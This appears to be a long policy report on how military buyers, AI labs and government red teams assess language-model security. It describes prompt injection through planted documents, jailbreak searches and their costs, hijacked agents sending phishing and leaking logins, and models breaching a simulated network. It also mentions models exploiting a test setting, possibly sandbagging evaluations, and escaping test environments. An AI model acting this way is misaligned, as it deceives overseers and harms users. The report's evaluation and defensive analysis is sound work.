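If a scan finds a weakness rated high or critical, the administrators fix it, and the team then retests the model in case the fix has disrupted it. If they can't fix the weakness before the system goes into use, the authorising official can refuse permission or justify going ahead in a plan of action and milestones, which is a running list of known weaknesses, with what the team will do about each one and by when.

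An entry for the summariser might record that the model followed hidden instructions in 0.5% of test documents, that planners must check every load limit against the original in the meantime, and that the vendor expects its next version to do better. The completion date is hard to set because nobody knows how to eliminate this risk. The department wants teams to track unmitigated risks and close them, which works well for an outdated software library that a team can replace, but this entry could stay on the list for the life of the system.

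An assessor reviews the complete file and passes it to the authorising official. If steps are missing or the evidence is insufficient, the official can grant only a limited authorisation with conditions. Otherwise the official considers how mature the system is, what it is for and how the team rated it. The official isn't responsible for how well the model performs but should take its performance figures into account.

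The department admits that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. This is manageable for ordinary software because officials have decades of experience with email servers and databases, but they have far less with language models. One official might see 0.5% as a small risk for a tool that saves hours of reading, while another might point out that the headquarters reads 2,000 documents a month from sources an enemy could reach. The Pentagon seems to recognise this gap, since it has made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

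Other commands can reuse the file, which the Pentagon calls reciprocity. This avoids much duplicated testing. A command that wants the same summariser for maintenance manuals could accept most of the headquarters' evidence, after checking that it suits the new use. The evidence about the data centre is easy to reuse, but the model's test results are less so, because a model that is reliable on port surveys may not be reliable on wiring diagrams.

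### Scanning for flaws that nobody has catalogued

The department writes that managing cyber risk requires infrastructure and models to be "free of exploitable vulnerabilities". For ordinary software, this goal is ambitious but meaningful. Security researchers record flaws in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where each entry describes a particular flaw in particular versions of a product. A scanner compares the software on a machine with the catalogue. If it finds a match, the usual remedy is to install the corrected version, which removes the flaw.

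Scanning the summariser is worthwhile because it might find a flaw in the code that loads the model, in the search step or in the web page where planners type their questions. Intruders routinely use such flaws, and an attacker who can take over the server doesn't need to trick the model.

But the model's tendency to follow the instructions on page 31 won't appear in the scan results. It comes from the weights as a whole, not from a faulty line of code. The same training makes the model follow the planner's instructions, so removing the tendency completely might ruin the product. It also appears in some attempts and not others. There is no corrected version to install. The vendor can train the model further, which may make the behaviour rarer but unintentionally change others.

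Testing can't show that a model is free of such weaknesses either. Suppose testers hide instructions in 1,000 surveys and the model obeys none of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. That is still 5% when *p* is 0.003, so the testers can't confidently rule out a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an enemy who got 200 doctored files into the folder would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^200). The chance would be higher if the enemy's instructions were better than the testers', and the enemy can keep improving them.

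So the phrase can't be literally true of a language model. The guide does contain three partial answers.

The Pentagon lists penetration testing as a control and also calls for adversarial testing in a realistic contested environment, where somebody is trying to interfere. This is the right kind of test for learned behaviour, but the department doesn't indicate how many attacks to try, how skilled the attackers should be or what success rate is acceptable. Two teams could therefore both write "penetration test completed" after very different amounts of work. The department also directs teams to scanning tools made for AI, but notes that they don't yet replace the ordinary scanners used on the infrastructure.

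Once the system is running, its owners should also monitor it for departures from the model's trained behaviour, hostile queries, and floods of junk input meant to influence its output. They should expect enemies to drive up the cost of monitoring. These checks would help if the summariser started answering in Russian. But a summary that leaves out one warning looks normal, and the owners can notice the omission only by comparing some of the summaries with the originals. An authorising official can accept the risk of not monitoring a system at all if the reasons are recorded.

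The third is re-authorisation. A system should get a new authorisation if its risk changes, and the department expects new scans whenever a team adds a model. This works if the team knows that something has changed. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can adjust it at any time, and enemies can invent a new kind of hidden instruction without the system changing.

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, identifies the underlying problem as the Pentagon's lack of standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. Summarising whatever arrives in a folder is one such use. The department had relied on pilot projects led by vendors, including one with Scale AI that began in February 2024. The memo mainly proposes that the department run its own tests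 before it awards a contract, attack the models itself, and repeat the tests after deployment. It also suggests a shared store of results. The memo is advocacy, and its budget of an extra $10 million looks small for the job. But an authorising official who had 500 realistic surveys to test a model on, and figures showing how other models had handled them, would be in a much better position than one with a clean scan.

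### What Congress, the White House and the NSA have added

In April 2024 the NSA and partner agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which gives advice to organisations that run other people's models. The agencies recommend inspecting a newly acquired model in an isolated environment before putting it on an office network, to look for malicious code and check that the file is genuine. They also recommend a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before a new version of a model goes live. For the headquarters, this is stricter than the Pentagon's own rule on replacing models, but it is only advice.

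Congress was more specific about threats in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model tampering, data leaks and supply-chain attacks. Congress included jailbreaks even though most of the Pentagon's users are vetted, so jailbreaks now count as a defence problem too.

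Section 1513 orders a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for companies that supply AI, building on the rules that defence contractors already follow. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the department's AI models and gives it until June 2027 to produce a common assessment method. That is close to what the Federation of American Scientists had asked for.

The White House wanted results sooner and gave officials 90 days from the signing of NSPM-11, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems and plan a range where agencies could test AI. The two orders that matter most to an authorising official had a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October. One was for a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, with guidance setting "baseline AI security practices". The other was for standard methods of testing and evaluating national security AI.

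Neither document seems to have become public by early December 2026. The agencies may still have met the deadline, since four senior White House officials have to review the joint strategy before publication and the test methods may stay classified. Contractors and allied governments can make little use of either document until it is published.

On 20 October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published narrower guidance, which lists ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent does something significant that its user didn't intend, such as breaking into a system or moving sensitive data during a test. (The agencies now write "super intelligence" for such technology, and the NSA's AI Security Center has become the Super Intelligence Security Center.) The practices would help a laboratory whose model escapes from a test environment, but they aren't a baseline for a headquarters that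 wants to use a model to read port surveys. The NSA doesn't present them as a response to NSPM-11.

The NSA will probably have a large say in what comes next. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, issued a week after NSPM-11, sets out new governance for the committee that maintains the catalogue of controls in Appendix B. It also makes the NSA's director the national manager for national security systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The agency has taken a leading part in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If any common tests emerge, authorising officials may first see them as new entries in the catalogue they already use.

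Experts disagree about how much NSPM-11 settles. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, calls the memo's standard "precise". That seems too generous, because the White House defined reliability without saying how many missed warnings per thousand surveys would count as failure. Nguyen is more convincing when he adds that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". The October documents were supposed to provide those means. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, and doubts whether people will trust the Trump administration to carry out its own rules.

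In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The standard test methods were not due for another five months, so the authorising officials for those networks must decide with the tools they already have.

### The British and NATO versions

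Britain puts more of the decision in one place. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is a directive that covers a system's ethics, safety and security from planning to disposal. A British team with a port survey summariser would have to address its accuracy, its effects on people and its resistance to tampering under that directive, whereas an American team uses a different office's toolkit to assess performance. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. This arrangement makes it harder for a dangerous omission to go unnoticed because two offices share the work. It may also give cybersecurity specialists less detailed guidance, because JSP 936 has nothing like Appendix B's long lists of controls.

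NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, is more general, since the alliance doesn't authorise its members' national systems. The allies commit to six principles of responsible use. Under the reliability principle, AI applications should have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and are tested for safety, security and robustness within those uses. The White House also wants robustness outside intended conditions. The NATO approach suits a summariser that reads only port surveys, because testers know what inputs to give it, but it is less helpful for a general chatbot that staff use for all kinds of tasks. The 2024 revision calls for testing arrangements across the alliance, which might eventually let one member rely on another's results. Until then, a summariser on a shared NATO network needs approval from the authority responsible for that network, even if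 the Pentagon has already authorised the same model for its own systems.

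## How does an AI lab decide that a model is secure enough to release?

A lab decides whether to release a model before an authorising official reviews a system built on it, such as a port survey summariser. The official approves one system for one job and knows who will use it, whereas the lab releases the model to anyone who can open an account and can't predict what most of them will ask. The lab therefore concentrates on whether the model could help someone cause a disaster. Customers have to test for themselves whether it summarises port surveys well.

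Labs explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model is secure enough to release. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three started from the same sequence of steps, although Anthropic has since moved away from part of it.

### From a dangerous ability to a release

A lab first lists the abilities it considers dangerous. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computers, and speeding up the research that produces the next models, which it calls self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers similar abilities and adds manipulating people on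 a large scale. A lorry falling through a weak pier would cause far less harm than OpenAI's threshold, and none of the frameworks requires a lab to test for that kind of accident.

The lab then sets thresholds for each ability. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon, and Critical if it opens up new routes. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only the goal. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds, which warn staff before a model reaches the dangerous level.

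Labs can't safely test whether a model could start an epidemic, so they test related skills. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. These viruses are harmless to people, but someone who can predict their evolution might also be better at designing a dangerous one. The test has no natural pass mark, so OpenAI chose a threshold, an error score of 9.40, based on a simple statistical baseline, internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Lower scores mean better predictions, and Astra's score of 13.13 meant it was less capable than the threshold. OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals could make a capable model look harmless. That version scored 12.58. The decimal places suggest more precision than the method can provide, and OpenAI admits that the threshold was difficult to set.

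If a model crosses a threshold, the lab has to add safeguards against misuse and guard the weights more closely. At OpenAI's High threshold, safeguards must be ready before release. At its Critical threshold, they must be in place even for internal use. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet this requirement.

At OpenAI, the company's leaders make the final decision after a panel of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and advises them. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the company judges what is sufficient. An authorising official at the Pentagon has just as much room for judgement, but doesn't work for the company that earns money if the system is approved.

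Anthropic has moved furthest from this sequence. In 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. In its system cards, Anthropic can then compare a new model with one it has already assessed. It opens its July card for Claude Opus 5 by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in the first assessment would carry over to every later assessment that relies on it.

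The other two labs also take their competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another lab releases an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, since one lab's precautions do little for society if the others take none. This argument makes sense when the aim is to protect the public, but an authorising official can't approve an insecure server on the grounds that another army uses a worse one.

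### Inside two system cards

The results of these steps go into the system card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's card of 17 November section by section. The card starts with an overview and an account of internal use, then covers the three dangerous abilities, safeguards, and then everyday behaviour and alignment, whereas in the September card for GPT-6 Astra the dangerous abilities came in chapter 10. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and self-improvement. It is the first model OpenAI has released that reached High for self-improvement.

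A model's card is partly a safety report and partly a product description. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5, the June 2026 model that began the series Fable 5.2 belongs to, has a virology test in chapter 2 and covers general abilities in chapter 8. Chapter 8 has at least seventeen sections and includes a simulated vending machine business.

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks get the most tests. OpenAI ran six automated benchmarks, had its own experts supervise the model as it attacked a browser and an operating system, and brought in Irregular, a security company. Hidden instructions in documents, the danger that most concerns the headquarters, get one section in the chapter on robustness. That section includes tests by another company, Gray Swan.

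No main heading in the GPT-6.2 card covers military or government customers. Governments appear in these system cards mostly as testers and sometimes as gatekeepers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records that the company showed its plans to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners.

Other parts of a card concern people the Pentagon doesn't employ, such as users under 18. OpenAI has separate tests for this group, which cover subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance on the model. These tests are meant to protect the user. OpenAI also checks whether the model refuses harmless requests, and reports that Astra refuses them less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship from the summer. That result would matter more than usual to a headquarters whose surveys discuss how to bring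 down a pier, because a model might mistake its requests for harmful ones.

### The user as the attacker

For the gravest risks, the attacker the labs have in mind is a customer who types ordinary requests and wants help with a nerve agent or an attack on a power grid. The people this customer would hurt may never have used the model.

Much of what a lab does for security follows from this view. It trains the model to refuse, which stops people who simply ask. It adds classifiers to catch requests and answers that get past the training. It also monitors accounts, because someone who fails once can rephrase the request and try again.

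According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when a classifier in Fable 5.2 flags a question about cybersecurity or biology, it often passes the question to a less capable model, which is less restrictive than refusing. If the summariser ran on Fable and a survey included a page on the port's computer network, a weaker model might write the summary, and the authorising official's test results would be for a different model from the one that wrote it.

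The labs also vary their safeguards by user. Teams in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards if the standard ones interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that look risky, and it reviews more of those users' activity. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model for finding and fixing security flaws, with access for trusted defenders. These arrangements resemble security clearances, although a lab knows far less about its customers than a government does about its cleared staff.

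Monitoring creates a more awkward problem for a military buyer. A lab can't spot a weapons project spread over many conversations unless it keeps them, and Anthropic requires customers of its Fable models to let it retain data for 30 days. This protects the public, but under those terms the headquarters would be leaving a month of questions about a foreign coastline with a private company, and an authorising official would have to treat that as a risk to confidentiality.

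### How the labs measure resistance to jailbreaks

OpenAI tests the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the finished product. The simpler of its two tests uses a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, which were instructed to get past older OpenAI models. The score is the share of attacks in which the new model, Astra, refuses to give harmful help. Half the prompts come from an attacker model that played no part in producing Astra's training data, because Astra might have learned only to recognise the kinds of prompts that one attacker model writes.

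In the harder test, the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach. It gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Small weaknesses therefore add up, as they did with the doctored surveys. A model that resisted 99% of attempts would resist all of 100 independent ones only 37% of the time, and a real attacker also learns from failed attempts.

Two days before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may overstate the improvement. OpenAI warns that older models do badly on its fixed prompts because attackers designed the prompts to beat them, and this probably affects the comparison with Sol too.

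Even so, 8.5% of those attacks got past the model, and the classifiers are meant to catch them. If the classifiers stopped 19 out of 20 attacks and failed independently of the model, about 0.4% of the attacks would succeed. But a disguise that gets an attack past the model may well get it past a classifier too.

New models aren't always more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become easier to jailbreak in some respects. It changed the point at which the model refuses high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial remedy. Customers who switched to the newer model for its abilities would have had no reason to expect weaker resistance unless they read the system card.

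SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related problem. Outside testers from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tried an early version of the model with its biological classifiers switched off. When they asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material, the model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on this test. With full safeguards on, every version had refused throughout. The safeguards would therefore probably have protected the public even without the update, but very little would have stopped a customer with special permission to use the model without classifiers from getting this help.

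### The price of a universal jailbreak

Labs' own figures are hard to compare because each lab writes its own tests. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, gave models from four companies the same test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, each of which works on most of the harmful requests in a field, so someone who finds one can reuse it.

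The researchers assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, mostly from public methods. They generated 1,000 by combining these methods at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. They also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the motive, and half were simpler and openly malicious.

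Testing every candidate jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers narrowed them down in stages. A candidate first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of another 24. The researchers tested the remaining candidates on all 72 requests and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random candidates and 385 of the red-teamer's 500 were universal in at least one field. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random candidates and 231 of the red-teamer's were. The researchers found no universal candidates against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

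They then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on random search. The estimate multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of candidates needed and the number of attempts on each. It counts near-duplicates as a single discovery and assumes a thrifty attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests before paying for a fuller test. On average, a universal jailbreak in any field cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices by field were as follows.

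| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

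"Over $14,200" is a lower bound, so spending that much does not guarantee success. The reasoning is the same as for the 1,000 doctored port surveys. If a universal jailbreak exists among combinations of this kind, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much. Other assumptions change the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. An AI grader judged the answers, and staff who checked 600 of its verdicts by hand found that it had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so some might have been useless to a real attacker.

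The clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol offer limited reassurance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more but work better against strong defences. They present their test as a minimum standard and warn that a model can pass it without being secure. A foreign intelligence service could also easily afford $14,200. All four companies' models have changed since July, so the prices may no longer apply.

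The biology results suggest that safeguards improve where a lab puts in the effort. The red-teamer's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. Safeguards in the other four fields were about as weak as before or weaker.

Timm and colleagues worry that a terrorist who is refused by one model will try another. Their own method shows how easy that can be, because they used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to write many of the harmful requests, as well as the sample answers for grading. Anthropic's safeguards protect the public less as long as an equally capable model will answer the same question.

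A military buyer can view these results differently. Gemini and Grok, the families with the weakest results, are two of the three on the Pentagon's portal. But the portal's users are vetted, and some officers might prefer a model that refuses less. The results also don't show how either model handles an instruction hidden in a survey, because every attack came from the user.

### The lab as its own examiner

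Each lab decides for itself what counts as dangerous. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in the same week that Anthropic placed a comparably strong model, Mythos, in a low risk category. A buyer who compared only the ratings would misjudge both models. The post adds that "Critical" is a good advertisement, because customers want powerful products. That may be true, but the rating also forced OpenAI to halt some of its own work.

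A lab can also change the tests it uses. OpenAI retired two biology tests in the September card. In one, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Some trial versions of the model inferred that only one answer was right because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. That is a good reason to drop a test, and Astra had scored below the danger threshold on both, so OpenAI wasn't hiding a failure. But outsiders know about the problem only because OpenAI chose to report it.

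A deeper difficulty is that tests for dangerous abilities only work if the model tries. Astra scored 0% on the protein test, although the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. The test may have been poor, but Mowshowitz worries more generally that a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes the related argument that a misaligned model could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests.

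The labs can reply that they publish much that counts against them. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, relied on OpenAI's own system card when it disputed the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra was the world's most aligned model. Few arms manufacturers publish material as useful to their critics. The labs can also point to outside testers such as SecureBio, whose report led to a fix before Astra went on sale.

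But the timetable for that work was tight. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. If a tester had found a problem that took two months to fix, OpenAI would have been in a difficult position. OpenAI controlled both the access and the launch date, whereas an authorising official can make a supplier wait until the evidence is good enough.

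Even a perfect test of the model would not cover the customer's system. OpenAI hasn't seen the headquarters' system prompt, its search step or its folder of surveys, and a mistake in any of them could make the system insecure even if the model scored well. Cards also go out of date. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic issued a list of corrections and noted that the original had described the first version of one set of safeguards. Within four weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had changed its card six times, most recently to add a new line of always-on agents that run on the same model.

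OpenAI continues to protect and monitor a model after release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work into three stages: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once customers have it. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and this takes significant computing power. The monitoring might well catch an agent that starts deleting a customer's files, but probably not a summary that leaves out a weak pier.

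## What do government red teams test, and what have they found?

Buyers and legislators have reason to want models tested by someone other than the lab. Four government bodies have published their own tests since January 2025: the Pentagon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. DARPA is also building a red team for battlefield vehicles.

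The Pentagon wanted to know what could go wrong for the staff and patients who rely on a model, while the British institute and the GAO wanted to know how a model could help its user harm other people. CAISI has asked both questions, though often about models from different countries.

### The Pentagon's tests of its own tools

The exercise closest to the port surveys tested language models for medical use. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran it for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which announced the outcome on 2 January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the armed forces tried three popular models in two roles, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The exercise resembles the port surveys because in both cases a summary can leave out a critical detail, such as a penicillin allergy or a weak pier.

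The participants were volunteers who knew the work, and most were probably not hackers. DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* reports that they wrote realistic requests about fictional patients and that, to prevent bias, the organisers did not tell them which models they were using. This is a sensible way to look for medical errors, since a doctor can spot a dangerous dose that a security specialist would miss. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* records that the office offered a financial bounty in an earlier exercise, in the spring of 2024.

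The Pentagon announced "over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases" but didn't define a finding. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some involved demographic bias, and shared little else. A finding could be one odd answer seen once or a fault that several people reproduced, and the total may count the same fault more than once. The word "potential" suggests that some findings were unconfirmed. Perez, who covered the announcement for MeriTalk, left that word out of her opening sentence and reported more than 800 vulnerabilities, which makes the models sound worse than the evidence supports.

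A count like this also grows with the amount of testing. Participants averaged about four findings each, and another 200 participants would probably have found more faults in the same three models. A reader would also need the number of conversations to estimate how often a model fails, and a separate count for each model to choose between them.

The Pentagon mainly wanted the findings as raw material. It planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, as Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* reports. Duplicates and doubtful cases do little harm for that purpose, because a tester can remove them, put the remaining cases to a new model and calculate its error rate. The office was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

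Even a good benchmark of this kind would not measure whether the clinician checks a summary against the original record. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to develop measures of how people and AI perform as a team, which would cover this.

Unlike the medical exercise, DARPA's SABER programme includes an enemy, played by a red team. The team is supposed to combine attacks on the AI with ordinary hacking, jamming and physical deception, and to try them on autonomous vehicles in realistic exercises. The most useful result would be how often a vehicle under attack fails its mission, which no other public test of military AI has measured. DARPA doesn't seem to have published any results by early December 2026. It may never publish the details, because they would show an enemy which attacks work.

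### Hijacked agents and malicious requests

CAISI, which is part of NIST, published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

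One set of tests covered agent hijacking, CAISI's name for prompt injection against an agent. CAISI considers this a growing risk because agents increasingly work with emails, websites and code from outside. The testers gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over their user's login details.

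Another set of tests measured how often models complied with openly malicious requests. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The two results are useful for different decisions. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. Either way, a buyer choosing between the two groups should prefer the American one. An authorising official who has already chosen an American model needs to know the American rate itself, because a summariser that follows one hidden instruction in twenty may be unacceptable even if its rivals follow many more.

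The 94% and the 8% are proper rates, but they depend on the jailbreak technique used. Labs know about common jailbreaks and can train their models to resist them, so the 8% probably understates how often a new or more skilful attack would succeed. The gap is still informative, because DeepSeek could have trained against the same well-known technique and either didn't try or didn't succeed.

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published findings on its ability, censorship and popularity in December 2025. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. It agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI did not report how often the model complied with malicious requests, or how often agents built on it could be hijacked, for example by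 a stranger's email.

All of these models are now old. CAISI has since assessed DeepSeek V4 and, in July 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed", a milder verdict than CAISI gave DeepSeek's models.

### A network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026, the British institute AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network it had built. Such a network, called a cyber range, is a set of connected computers on which a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover when something fails. This one imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research.

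In its earlier ranges, the institute deliberately included a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has no such route, so the models had to discover weaknesses that its designers didn't know about. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

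| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but they make a success rate below 78% unlikely, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs (0.78^12).

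Newspapers focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some also contrasted that time with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it. It would be fairer to compare the run with human attackers on the same network.

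Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't apply to the public product. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching for intruders. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started like an intruder who already has a foothold, although they had no passwords. The institute plans to test that starting point and a fully external one separately in the next version.

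The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because other conditions made the task harder, or could have. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through.

AISI treats the results as support for OpenAI's own rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework has two routes to that level. One involves attacking a hardened target in a new way, and Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can do this. Someone could object that a network with no active defenders is only partly hardened, but the models found their own way through it and built some of their own tools. The other route involves unknown flaws in many real systems, and a test on one invented company can't show that the models meet it.

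The institute had expected the range to challenge models for much longer. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier range with a planted 32-step route. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The British institute and CAISI gave China's Kimi K3 the same test in a joint assessment in July. TechInformed reports that it completed the range in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview's three successes to Kimi K3's one are too few to show that it was three times as good. If two equally capable models had four successes between them, the split would be at least as uneven as three to one more than half the time by chance. The average number of steps completed is a better guide when so few runs succeed.

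K3's safeguards blocked neither the development of exploits nor attacks on networks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed notes that the American models in that comparison had their safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't get those versions, whereas anyone could soon download K3. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it exaggerates how useful the American models would be to a criminal.

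### Four chatbots and two plots

The GAO tested finished products in the form available to ordinary customers, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked for a study of how people might misuse AI. Investigators talked to experts and chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), they identified the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to a scenario.

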